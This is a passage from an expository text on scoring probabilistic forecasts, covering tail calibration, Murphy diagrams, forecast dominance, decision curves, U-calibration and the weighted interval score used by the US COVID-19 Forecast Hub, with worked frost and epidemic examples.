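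The proof needs only the definition of propriety. Let G be the true distribution and F a distribution with a heavier tail. A forecaster reports the mixture M, which gives weight λ to F and 1 − λ to G. As before, S(P, Q) is the expected penalty for reporting P when the truth is Q. Because the score is proper, S(M, M) ≤ S(G, M). Expected penalties under a mixture are averages of those under its parts, so

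(1 − λ)S(M, G) + λS(M, F) ≤ (1 − λ)S(G, G) + λS(G, F).

Propriety also means that S(M, F) is at least S(F, F). Substituting this and rearranging gives

S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)].

The right-hand side shrinks to zero with λ. But for any λ above zero, the far tail of M comes almost entirely from F.

For example, suppose tonight's forecast is correct, and a second forecaster mixes it with 0.1% of a normal distribution that has the same mean and a standard deviation of 15 °C. The expected CRPS rises by only about two millionths of a degree, but the stated chance of −13 °C or lower rises from about one in 3.5 million to one in 6,300. An engineer designing a pipeline for such temperatures would care about the difference but could not detect it from any realistic record of scores.

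Asking forecasters directly about the tail doesn't help either. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, describes a tail by numbers such as how quickly the probability of larger values declines. For a mixture of distributions, such a number is set by the part with the heavier tail, however small that part is. If a strictly consistent score existed for the number, expected penalties would change gradually as the heavy-tailed part grew from nothing. When that part was very small, the light-tailed answer would still have the lower expected penalty, even though the correct answer had already jumped to the heavy-tailed value. Pairing expected shortfall with a quantile made it possible to score, but Brehmer and Strokorb proved that, under mild conditions, no finite set of well-behaved scorable quantities determines these tail numbers.

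This matters little in practice, because few users need the shape of a tail for its own sake. A dam operator may need the 99.9% quantile of river flow, and one can score forecasts of that quantile, although scoring them reliably requires a long record.

### Tail calibration

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, showed that this negative result also holds when several proper scores are used together. They proposed instead checking whether forecasts of extremes agree with what happened. Their method splits this check into how often outcomes exceed a high threshold t and by how much.

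To check how often, one divides the number of outcomes above t by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. The ratio should be close to 1. To check how far, one calculates an excess PIT for each outcome y above t:

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

This is the forecast probability of a value of at most y, given that the value exceeds t. These probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, like ordinary PIT values. A forecaster is tail calibrated if both conditions hold more and more closely as t rises towards the largest possible outcome.

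Both checks are necessary. A forecaster who predicts the right number of extreme events over the years but assigns the high probabilities to the wrong days tends to underestimate the size of an extreme event when it happens. A forecaster who gives every extreme event twice the probability it should have may still describe their sizes perfectly. A flat histogram of ordinary PIT values doesn't guarantee that a forecast passes either check.

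Allen and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. They corrected a weather ensemble with either a logistic or a generalised extreme value distribution, the latter of which can have a heavier upper tail. The logistic forecasts scored about 1% better on CRPS, so a user choosing by CRPS would have picked them. But their tails were much too light at thresholds of 10 and 15 mm, which about 1% and 0.5% of observations exceeded, so they understated the risk of heavy rain.

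The extreme value forecasts were much better calibrated in the tail, but statistical tests still found errors in the predicted amounts above 5 and 10 mm, and weak evidence of an error in how often rain exceeded 15 mm. Tail calibration, like ordinary calibration, doesn't measure how informative a forecast is.

### Training models for extremes

A modeller who wants better forecasts of extremes can use these measures when fitting the model. If the model could represent the true distribution, fitting it with any strictly proper score would recover that distribution, given enough data. Real models can't represent it exactly, so the choice of score determines which errors remain.

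Wessel and colleagues fitted their British wind model with the threshold-weighted CRPS, concentrating on winds above each station's 90th percentile. On new data, the threshold-weighted score improved by about 1.3% on average, but the ordinary CRPS worsened by about 3 to 4%. When they instead minimised the ordinary CRPS plus 20 times the threshold-weighted one, they kept most of the improvement, and the ordinary CRPS worsened by less than 2%. The method needed data from many stations and helped little when they fitted the model to one station at a time.

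*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with a direct penalty for tail miscalibration. The study used three kinds of model for the same 124 stations: a simple statistical model, a neural network that outputs a bell curve cut off at zero, and a generative network that simulates wind speeds. About 2.5% of observations exceeded the threshold of 12.5 metres per second, and higher thresholds would have left too few cases. The table shows changes relative to models trained on the CRPS alone, so negative numbers are improvements.

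| Model and addition to the CRPS | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, tail penalty | −65% | +187% | +4.8% |
| Simple model, threshold-weighted CRPS | −45% | +14% | +0.1% |
| Neural network, tail penalty | −2% | +16% | +0.1% |
| Neural network, threshold-weighted CRPS | −49% | −10% | +0.1% |
| Generative network, tail penalty | −57% | +42% | +1.0% |
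| Generative network, threshold-weighted CRPS | −49% | −1% | +0.2% |

The simple model's overall miscalibration rose by 187%, but from a small base, and its tail miscalibration fell by more in absolute terms. Adding the threshold-weighted CRPS was the better trade-off, since it roughly halved tail miscalibration in all three models while barely worsening their CRPS.

The neural networks also showed that an ordinary score reveals little about extremes. Wessel and colleagues trained the same network 100 times on the CRPS, changing only the random elements of the training. The 100 versions had nearly identical CRPS values and almost equally flat PIT histograms, but some were reasonably well calibrated for strong winds and others were badly miscalibrated.

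## Which forecast is better for which user, from 2016

For a yes/no event such as frost, an analyst can calculate what each forecaster would cost users at every cost-loss ratio. In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015, published in a journal in 2016), Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues extended this approach to forecasts of quantiles, means and expectiles. They proved that every consistent score for such a forecast is a weighted mix of elementary scores. Each elementary score is the regret from one simple decision, meaning how much worse the user did than someone who knew the outcome. Schervish's 1989 result for yes/no events is a special case of theirs.

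### The regret from a single decision

Suppose a shop buys umbrellas for 4 euros and sells them for 10, and unsold umbrellas are worthless. Stocking a 21st umbrella adds 6 euros of profit if at least 21 customers want one and loses 4 euros otherwise. The shop should therefore stock it if the chance of selling it is above 40%, or equivalently if the 60% quantile of demand is above 20.

In general, let α be the profit on a sale divided by the sum of that profit and the loss on an unsold item, here 6/10. The shop receives a forecast x of the α-quantile and stocks the item if x is above a threshold θ. If demand turns out to be y, the elementary score is

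- 1 − α if y ≤ θ < x, when the shop stocked the item and nobody bought it,
- α if x ≤ θ < y, when a customer wanted the item and the shop had not stocked it,
- 0 otherwise.

When θ = 20, this is the shop's regret over the 21st umbrella, measured in units of 10 euros. Ehm and colleagues describe the same decision as a bet on whether y will exceed θ.

Adding up the regrets over all thresholds gives a score for the whole order. If the shop orders 20 umbrellas and customers want 26, it loses six sales and 36 euros of profit. The ordinary quantile score is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, the same loss in units of 10 euros.

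Other consistent scores for the quantile give the thresholds unequal weights. Each first transforms the forecast and the outcome by a function g that never decreases, and the weight at a threshold is the slope of g there. If g is the logarithm, the weight at θ is 1/θ, so a mistake at a threshold of 10 umbrellas counts ten times as much as one at 100.

For the mean, the decision is whether to pay a fixed price θ for an uncertain return y. An investor who trusts the forecast x buys if x is above θ. Her regret is |y − θ| if θ lies between the forecast and the outcome, and zero otherwise. If she pays 100 euros and gets back 80, her regret is 20 euros, and if she declines and the return is 140, it is 40. Squared error weights all prices equally. QLIKE, which depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast, weights them by 1/θ², so a price of 10 euros counts a hundred times as much as a price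 of 100.

Expectiles are the right forecasts for the same investor when the tax authority treats gains and losses differently. Suppose a deal is equally likely to return 80 or 140 euros. Without tax, she should pay up to the mean, 110 euros. If the state takes half of any profit and gives no relief for losses, she should pay at most 100 euros. At that price, she is equally likely to lose 20 euros or to gain 40 and keep 20 after tax. That limit is the expectile at level 1/3. Ehm and colleagues considered this the first economic interpretation of expectiles, which some statisticians had called hard to interpret.

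### Murphy diagrams and dominance

A Murphy diagram plots a forecaster's average elementary score against the threshold θ. Ehm and colleagues named it after Allan Murphy, who in 1977 had drawn similar diagrams for weather events. For a yes/no event, θ is the cost-loss ratio.

Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, cover the same 100 nights, 20 of which have frost. Anna's record is the one used earlier for the two growers. She gives a 5% chance of frost on 60 nights, 25% on 20 nights and 60% on 20 nights, and frost follows on 3, 5 and 12 of them. Ben correctly identifies 40 nights as safe and gives them a 0% chance. He can't tell the other 60 apart, so he gives each a one-in-three chance, and all 20 frosts fall on those nights. Both forecasters' probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly.

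The table shows the average regret per night for growers with a crop worth 1,000 euros.

| Cost-loss ratio | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, regret in euros | 16 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Ben, regret in euros | 8 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 120 | 100 | 40 |

The curves cross at 0.15. The strawberry grower, whose ratio is 0.1, does better with Ben, because he never leaves her crop exposed to a frost. The apple grower, whose ratio is 0.4, does better with Anna, because Ben never gives a probability high enough to make heating worthwhile.

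Anna has a better Brier score than Ben (0.114 against 0.133) and a better logarithmic score (0.366 against 0.382). But Ben is the better forecaster for anyone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.125 or less, which includes every real weather user for whom Richardson collected a ratio. An analyst who reported only the two scores would have recommended the wrong forecaster to all of those users.

One forecaster dominates another if her average elementary score is at least as good at every threshold. She then does at least as well under every consistent score, and no user whose decision depends on the forecast quantity has a reason to prefer the other forecaster. Checking this on real data requires only a finite number of comparisons. For quantiles, the average score can change only at the forecasts and outcomes, so comparing the forecasters at those points is enough.

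Dominance can be rare. Ehm and colleagues checked for it in a small example from Merkle and Steyvers, with ten forecasters and 21 world events, using data that Ehm and colleagues describe as artificial but modelled on real forecasts. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs. In each of the other 42, which forecaster ranks higher depends on the proper score used.

The usual 95% confidence bands on a Murphy diagram apply to each threshold separately, so one forecaster may seem significantly better at some threshold only because of sampling error. *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles* (2017) offers a single test of whether one forecaster beats another under all consistent scores.

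Some kinds of forecast have no equally simple diagram. In *Facets of Forecast Evaluation*, Jordan (2016) derives elementary scores for expected shortfall reported with a quantile, but explains why the approach fails for events with three or more categories. With that many categories, the scores that can't be split into simpler ones are so numerous that some of them come arbitrarily close to any proper score. Diagrams are still possible for a limited class of scores, such as those whose expected value under honest reporting is a sum of separate terms, one for each category. That class includes the Brier and logarithmic scores but not the spherical score.

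### Three displays for a probability forecast

A Murphy diagram shows which users benefit from a forecast but not what is wrong with it. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore recommend showing it with two other curves, and call the set a triptych. A reliability curve shows calibration by plotting the observed frequency of the event, estimated by isotonic regression instead of binning, against the forecast probability. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows discrimination. It treats each forecast probability above a threshold as a warning and, for every threshold, plots the share of events that had a warning against the share of non-events that had one.

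Suppose a colleague of Anna's sorts the nights as she does but says 80% where she says 60%. His ROC curve is identical to hers, because an ROC curve depends only on the order of the probabilities. His reliability curve falls below the diagonal at 80%, and his Murphy curve is worse than hers only for ratios between 0.6 and 0.8, so the growers in the example would not notice his mistake. Ben's ROC curve crosses Anna's once, as his Murphy curve does. Dimitriadis and colleagues proved that when both forecasters are calibrated, their ROC curves always cross the same number of times as their Murphy curves.

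In a comparison of solar-flare forecasts, the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But its logarithmic score was infinite, against 0.587 for Dublin, because it had at least once given zero probability to an outcome that then occurred. The Murphy curve for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration was lower than the Korean agency's at every cost-loss ratio, so no user in the cost-loss model should have preferred the Korean forecasts to the American ones.

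### When scores must agree

If Anna knew everything Ben knows and more, and both used their information perfectly, the choice of proper score wouldn't matter, because she would do at least as well as he does on average under all of them. She could always issue his forecast, but her expected score is at least as good when she reports what she believes. Holzmann and Eulert proved this in general in *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014).

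Patton (2019) showed in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (journal version 2020) that different scores are sure to rank two forecasters the same way if one forecaster's information includes the other's, both models are correct, and neither contains estimation error. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the score.

In Patton's example of forecasters with separate information, an economic quantity is the sum of three independent parts: a routine swing of plus or minus 1, a crisis that subtracts 5 with a probability of 5%, and noise. The swing forecaster foresees only the swing and correctly forecasts a mean of either 0.75 or −1.25. The crisis forecaster foresees only crises and correctly forecasts either 0 or −5. With a noise variance of 1, the crisis forecaster has the lower expected squared error, 2.00 against 2.19. A user whose decision depends on whether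 the mean is above −3 needs the crisis forecaster, because the swing forecaster never forecasts less than −1.25. A user with a threshold of 0.5 learns nothing from the crisis forecaster, who never forecasts more than 0. Patton found that the crisis forecaster is better under scores that emphasise low thresholds, and the swing forecaster is better under scores that emphasise high ones.

Estimation error can have the same effect. Patton simulated a slow-moving series similar to US inflation and compared a forecast of no change with a model of the correct form, whose coefficients he estimated from the latest 100 observations. The no-change forecast had the lower squared error even though its form was wrong, but the estimated model did better under scores that put much more weight on thresholds at one end of the scale.

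Real inflation forecasts showed similar reversals. Patton compared one-year-ahead forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with those from the University of Michigan's survey of consumers for 1982 to 2016. The professionals had a slightly lower squared error, but the consumers did better under scores that put enough weight on high inflation. Ehm and colleagues' Murphy diagram for nearly the same period suggests this was because the consumers' forecasts better matched the high inflation rates up to 1992. With fewer than 140 quarters of data, neither study found a statistically significant difference, so the reversal may not reflect a lasting advantage for either group.

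In some comparisons, the same forecast is better under every score. Ehm and colleagues compared the professionals' probabilities of a current-quarter recession with those of a model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Over 186 quarters, the professionals had lower regret at every cost-loss ratio, and their advantage was statistically clear at low ratios. They could use news from within the quarter.

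One forecaster can also dominate another when their information is separate. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* shows that, among mean forecasts that need no correction, one dominates another exactly when it is more variable in a strict sense, meaning that every convex function of the forecast has an average at least as high. Suppose an outcome is the sum of four independent and equally variable parts. A forecaster who knows two of them dominates one who knows only one of the others. A higher variance alone isn't enough. Anna's probabilities have a higher variance than Ben's, but his reach 0% and hers don't, so neither forecaster dominates. If forecasts need correction, extra variability may be noise.

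In special cases, specifying the functional is enough to settle the ranking. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) considers forecasts of shares that add up to one, for which an average can be defined in several ways. If the average is based on the Fisher–Rao geometry, a particular way of measuring distance, all consistent scores rank any two forecasters the same way. For more common averages, the ranking still depends on the score, and for some others no consistent score exists.

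### How standard scores choose between wrong forecasts

A proper score is best on average for the true distribution, but real forecasters rarely issue that distribution. In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) compared how heavily common scores penalise forecasts that are wrong in opposite directions. They proved that the CRPS always penalises a distribution that is too wide by some factor more than one that is too narrow by the same factor. The logarithmic score penalises the narrow one more for normal distributions and most other families they examined.

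Tonight's temperature forecast has a mean of 2 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C. Suppose it is correct, and two other forecasters give the same mean, but one doubles the standard deviation and the other halves it.

| Standard deviation | Excess CRPS | Excess logarithmic score | Stated chance of frost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C, too wide | 0.27 °C | 0.32 | 37% |
| 3 °C, correct | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 1.5 °C, too narrow | 0.14 °C | 0.81 | 9% |

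The narrow forecast has the better CRPS, and the wide one has the better logarithmic score. The strawberry grower should use the wide forecast, which correctly leads her to cover her crop. With the narrow one she would leave it exposed, because the 9% chance it gives is just below her threshold. The apple grower would make the right decision with either.

Buchweitz and colleagues found the same pattern in the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths in the United States. Seven of the ten leading teams changed rank when the CRPS replaced the logarithmic score. One went from sixth to second and another from fourth to eighth. Teams with relatively wide distributions generally ranked at least as high under the logarithmic score as under the CRPS. A health agency that selects models by CRPS alone should therefore check whether it is selecting overconfident models.

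The choice of score also matters when developers train a model. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, studied TabPFN and TabICL, large pretrained models that predict one column of a table from the others. Both produce full distributions, but the usual benchmarks evaluate them mainly on errors in the mean. Landsgesell and colleagues trained the models further with different proper scores and found that this changed their performance on several measures. Training on a score didn't always give the best result on that score. They recommend matching the evaluation score to the decision, but choosing the training score by experiment.

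Some researchers want to build a particular decision into the score. A classifier often has to name the single most likely category, yet under the Brier score a wrong classification can score better than a right one. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) discusses an example with three categories. A forecast of 51%, 49% and 0% names the first category and scores 0.520 if the second occurs. A forecast of 34%, 33% and 33% gets a worse score, 0.653, when the first category occurs, even though it classified correctly.

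Earlier work had added a fixed penalty for every wrong classification so that any right one scores better than any wrong one. Ahmadian calculated how large the penalty must be. With c categories, the worst Brier score for a right classification approaches 1 − 1/c, and the best for a wrong one approaches 1/2, so any penalty above 1/2 − 1/c is enough. For three categories this threshold is 0.17, a quarter of the published penalty of 0.67. With suitable treatment of ties, the penalised score remains strictly proper.

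Whether this property is desirable depends on the user. In the example, the forecast with the wrong top category gave the category that occurred a 49% chance, and the forecast with the right one gave it only 34%. A doctor who tests for that category when its probability is above 40% would have done better with the first forecast. The penalty suits users who act only on the most likely category, and for them the misclassification rate already measures what matters. Ahmadian's experiment on selecting trained models did not settle the question. Larger penalties were associated with better classification in tests with ten categories, but the pattern was indistinguishable from noise and did not recur with 47 categories.

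### Scoring only the plausible decisions

Medical researchers have long preferred to evaluate risk models at thresholds that doctors might actually use. In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, which plots a model's net benefit at each threshold. If a doctor would accept nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer, she should order a biopsy when the risk is above 10%. At a threshold c, the net benefit is

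share of patients correctly treated − share unnecessarily treated × c/(1 − c).

At 10%, the factor c/(1 − c) is 1/9, so nine unnecessary biopsies cancel out one cancer found.

Suppose two risk models give 100 patients the same probabilities that Anna and Ben gave for the 100 nights, and 20 patients have cancer. At the 10% threshold, doctors using Anna's model biopsy 40 patients and find 17 cancers, for a net benefit of 0.17 − 0.23/9, or 0.144. Doctors using Ben's model biopsy 60 and find all 20, for a net benefit of 0.20 − 0.40/9, or 0.156. Biopsying everyone would give 0.111. The difference between Ben's model and Anna's is equivalent to finding one more cancer per 90 patients with no more unnecessary biopsies.

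Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, explain how this relates to proper scores. Net benefit at threshold c equals the share of patients with the disease, minus the regret divided by 1 − c, so at any single threshold it ranks models exactly as a Murphy diagram does. Melissa Assel and colleagues argued in 2017 that the Brier score is unsuitable for medicine because it averages over thresholds that no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues accept this objection but conclude that the regret should be averaged over only the plausible thresholds.

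The bounded Brier score measures average regret over a chosen range of thresholds, and it is easy to compute. Each probability outside the range is moved to the nearest end, and an amount that depends only on the outcome is subtracted from the resulting Brier score. For thresholds between 5% and 20%, the average regret is 0.055 for Anna's model and 0.050 for Ben's, so Ben's is better over this range, although Anna's is better under the full Brier score. The bounded score is proper, but it gives forecasters no reason to distinguish between probabilities beyond the same end of the range, such as 30% and 90%.

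A range of thresholds is easier to justify than a single one when doctors and patients disagree about how harmful missed cases and false alarms are. It also makes the evaluator's assumptions visible. Accuracy, the share of correct classifications, relies on the much less plausible assumption that both errors are equally harmful, which corresponds to a single threshold of 50%. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning, its fairness and its use in health. Accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers at two of the three conferences, while fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score.

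Averaging regret over thresholds assumes that users can make each decision separately. If a hospital has ten intensive-care beds, treating one patient may mean turning away another. In such cases, Flores and colleagues recommend measuring how well the model ranks patients, for example by the share of the ten selected patients who need a bed.

### Guarantees for every user

Computer scientists have tried to protect all users at once instead of deciding which ones matter. Robert Kleinberg, Renato Paes Leme and colleagues introduced a measure for this in *U-Calibration: Forecasting for an Unknown Agent* (2023). A user's regret is the total loss from following the forecasts minus the total loss from the best fixed action, chosen with hindsight. The U-calibration error is the largest regret among all possible users with bounded gains and losses. They proved that every such user avoids substantial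 regret on average if and only if this error is small relative to the number of forecasts. Doing well under a single score, such as the Brier score, does not guarantee this.

Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu proposed a stricter standard, calibration decision loss, in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024). It is the most that any user with bounded payoffs could gain from replacing each forecast probability with the observed frequency of the event when that probability was forecast.

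Suppose two colleagues sort the nights as Anna does but replace her 60% forecast with other probabilities. The table shows the loss, in euros per night, to the worst-affected grower with a crop worth 1,000 euros.

| Forecasts | Loss compared with the best fixed policy | Loss compared with recalibrated forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Anna: 5%, 25%, 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfident colleague: 5%, 25%, 80% | 40 | 40 |
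| Cautious colleague: 5%, 25%, 50% | 0 | 20 |
| 20% every night | 0 | 0 |

The overconfident colleague persuades a grower with a cost-loss ratio just below 0.8 to protect on 20 nights when the real chance is only 60%, and the grower would have done better never protecting. The cautious colleague leads a grower with a ratio just above 0.5 never to protect. That is this grower's best fixed policy, so U-calibration detects no problem, but she would save 20 euros a night if she knew that 50% meant 60%.

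Both guarantees are easier to achieve than ordinary calibration when nothing is known about how the outcomes arise. Ordinary calibration error is the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, and no method can guarantee that it shrinks as fast as 1/√T over T forecasts. Kleinberg and colleagues' method achieves that rate for average U-calibration error, and Hu and Wu's method comes within a logarithmic factor of it for calibration decision loss. After 10,000 forecasts, 1/√T is 1% of the largest amount at stake, although the guarantees also involve a constant factor.

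The last row of the table shows the main limitation. A forecaster who says 20% every night gets a perfect result on both measures but does not help users tell one night from another. The guarantees mean that users can safely act on the probabilities, but the probabilities may still be uninformative. Choosing between forecasters still requires a score or a Murphy diagram. Both measures also depend on the worst-affected user, who may not exist. For example, the overconfident colleague harms nobody if no real grower has a ratio between 0.6 and 0.8.

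### One standard score or a tailored one

Gneiting had advised organisations either to announce the score or to name the functional. Patton argued that they must announce the score, because forecasters' models are never perfect and the best imperfect model depends on the score. In his example, the outcome depends on the square of a predictor but the forecaster fits a straight line. The best slope is 2 under squared error, 1 under a score that emphasises low thresholds and 4 under one that emphasises high thresholds. All three scores are consistent for the mean, so a forecaster told only to predict the mean could not know which line to choose.

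Ehm and colleagues called this "a very valid point", particularly when forecasters are paid, and noted that the competition site Kaggle tells entrants which score it will use before a contest begins. But they listed several situations in which no single score is available. A national weather service has many kinds of users, a company may keep its costs secret, and a researcher developing a general method has no particular user in mind.

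General-purpose scores also have practical advantages. If every study of rainfall forecasts reports the CRPS, readers can compare methods tested on the same data without learning a new measure each time. A fixed standard prevents analysts from choosing a favourable score after seeing the results. For example, an analyst could make either Anna or Ben the winner by averaging regret only over ratios below 0.15 or only over ratios above it. Murphy diagrams make such a choice visible but don't prevent it, so anyone who uses a restricted range should set it in advance.

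These are good reasons to report a standard score, but not to use it to choose a forecast for a user whose costs are known. Standard scores also favour some users over others, as the example of Anna and Ben shows. When one organisation makes one kind of decision, it should announce a score based on that decision and judge forecasters by it. When there are many users, the evaluator can report a standard score with a Murphy diagram, and publish the individual forecasts and outcomes so that users can calculate the regret for their own decisions.

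## Epidemic forecasts and the scoring of intervals, from 2020

When COVID-19 reached the United States in early 2020, dozens of research groups, companies and individuals began forecasting cases and deaths. Organisers of earlier flu and dengue forecasting contests had asked for a probability for each of a fixed set of ranges, and had used the logarithmic score to judge the forecasts. Suitable ranges were hard to choose for COVID-19 because counts differed enormously between places and changed quickly. Forecasters therefore submitted central prediction intervals, and the organisers needed a score that accounted for both the width of an interval and whether it contained the outcome.

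### The interval score

Such a score already existed. Robert Winkler had published it in 1972, building on work from the late 1960s, and Gneiting and Raftery promoted it again in 2007. For a central interval from l to u with a nominal coverage of 1 − α, the interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval),

where the distance is zero if the outcome is inside. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so the fine is 20 times the distance.

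Tonight's 90% interval runs from −2.93 to 6.93 °C. If the minimum is −1 °C, the score is just the interval's width, about 9.9 °C. If the minimum is −4 °C, it falls 1.07 °C below the interval, and the penalty raises the score to about 31 °C. The narrow forecast, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, has a 90% interval only 1.6 °C wide, but it would score about 45 °C if the minimum were −1 °C.

The interval score is 2/α times the sum of the quantile scores for the two endpoints. For a 90% interval, the forecaster therefore does best to report her true 5% and 95% quantiles.

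This score can detect faults that overall coverage misses. The forecaster in the earlier example issues the mean plus or minus 5.2 °C every night, although the standard deviation is 2 °C on half the nights and 4 °C on the others. Her intervals contain 90% of the minima, but their average score is about 14.1 °C, compared with 12.4 °C for a forecaster who adjusts the width to each night's standard deviation.

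Scores are comparable only between intervals with the same nominal coverage. An honest 80% interval for tonight has an expected score of 10.5 °C, which is better than the 12.4 °C for an honest 90% interval. Cooke (2022, *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*) objects that experts could therefore improve their scores by giving intervals with lower coverage. Organisers can prevent this by fixing the coverage level in advance.

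### Which intervals can be scored

A request for a "90% interval" is ambiguous, because many intervals can have a 90% chance of containing the outcome. If rainfall on a wet day has an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 mm, the central 90% interval runs from 0.5 to 30 mm, while the shortest runs from 0 to 23 mm.

Askanazi and colleagues concluded that ranking two sets of intervals is "perhaps unsolvable" for a researcher who knows only their nominal coverage. In one of their examples, the shortest 75% interval has a width of 0.13 and exactly the right coverage. A rival forecaster aims for the central 75% interval but gets both ends wrong, producing an interval with a width of 0.19 and only 70% coverage. The rival still gets the better interval score, 0.26 against 0.29, because its endpoints are closer to the quantiles that the score rewards. Askanazi and colleagues took such results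 as a reason to replace intervals with full distributions.

Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, showed which kinds of interval are elicitable. Central intervals, which they call equal-tailed, are elicitable because their endpoints are two quantiles. Many scores are consistent for them, but Winkler's is essentially the only one that treats misses above and below alike and doesn't change when the same amount is added to the forecast and the outcome. A modal interval, which has a fixed length and is placed where it is most likely to contain the outcome, is also elicitable, and its only consistent score is essentially a count of misses.

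The shortest interval is generally not elicitable. One published example can be read as a forecast of repair times. On an ordinary day, a repair has a 90% chance of taking less than an hour, spread evenly over that hour, and a 10% chance of taking between two and five hours. On a busy day, the 90% is spread evenly over the first two hours instead. The shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1 hour on an ordinary day and 0 to 2 hours on a busy day.

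Now suppose there is a 1% chance that today is busy. The probability of finishing within an hour falls to 89.55%, so the shortest 90% interval jumps to 0 to 2 hours. But the expected penalties under any score change only gradually, so no score can elicit the shortest interval, just as none can elicit the shape of a distribution's tail.

Brehmer and Gneiting also proved that no score works for the shortest interval across single-peaked distributions of counts in general, which matters for forecasts of cases and deaths. They left open whether a score exists for some smoother families, such as mixtures of normal distributions. An organiser can avoid the problem by asking for specific quantiles, which follows Gneiting's earlier advice to name the functional. The difficulty that Askanazi and colleagues described arises only when nobody has told forecasters which interval to report.

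### The weighted interval score

A single interval leaves out most of the predictive distribution. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub therefore asked for a median and eleven central intervals, with nominal coverage of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, then 95% and 98%. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explained how to combine them into a weighted interval score, or WIS. With K intervals and a median m, it is

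WIS = [½|y − m| + (α₁/2)IS₁ + … + (α_K/2)IS_K] / (K + ½).

The weight α/2 cancels the factor 2/α in the penalty, so each interval contributes α/2 times its width, plus any distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The WIS equals twice the average quantile score over the 23 reported quantiles. The CRPS is twice the average over all levels, so the WIS approximates it. If tonight's minimum is −1 °C, the WIS is 1.60 °C and the CRPS is 1.81 °C. The WIS is lower here because the Hub's levels are more closely spaced in the tails, where the quantile scores are small for this outcome. If a forecaster issues only a median, the WIS is the absolute error.

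The WIS also splits into spread, overprediction and underprediction. In this example, spread, which comes from the widths of the intervals, contributes 0.64 °C, and overprediction contributes 0.96 °C because the forecast was too warm. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* uses the labels in this way, but some papers swap "overprediction" and "underprediction", so readers should check the formula before drawing conclusions about bias.

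Bracher and colleagues used the split to compare one-week-ahead forecasts of US flu activity in the 2016–17 season from two models, KCDE and SARIMA. KCDE's 80% intervals contained every outcome, and SARIMA's contained 88%. SARIMA's coverage was closer to 80%, but KCDE had the better WIS, 0.25 percentage points against 0.35. The models' intervals had similar average widths, and SARIMA scored worse because its penalties for misses were larger.

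The WIS also resembles the CRPS in how it scores outcomes far from the forecast. Bracher and colleagues gave an example in which a hospital needs 190 beds. One forecast had a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the other a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. Lower scores are better. The first forecast does slightly better on the logarithmic score, 9.37 to 9.69, because its wider distribution gave 190 a higher probability. The second does better on the WIS, 88.9 to 105.3 (values from Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Correction*). It would have led the hospital to prepare more beds, although still far too few.

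The Hub also had a practical reason to avoid the logarithmic score. The score requires a probability for the observed outcome, and quantiles give no clear way to calculate one outside the 98% interval. With 50 states, even a perfect forecaster would have about one outcome a week outside that interval, and these outcomes could dominate the average score.

### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

A laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched the United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. By May 2022 it had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Each week the Hub combined the submissions into an ensemble forecast, which the CDC used in its public communications. From late July 2020, each quantile of the ensemble forecast for deaths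 was the median of the corresponding quantiles from the submitted models.

The main evaluation, *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022), compared 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. Because the models did not all cover the same weeks and states, Cramer and colleagues compared each pair on the forecasts that both had made. They then combined the pairwise WIS ratios into a relative WIS for each model, scaled so that a simple baseline scored 1. The baseline's median was the latest weekly count, with uncertainty based on past changes. The table shows six of the models.

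| Model | Relative WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 0.75 | 22% | 52% |
| Hub baseline | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 9% | 31% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 46% | 87% |

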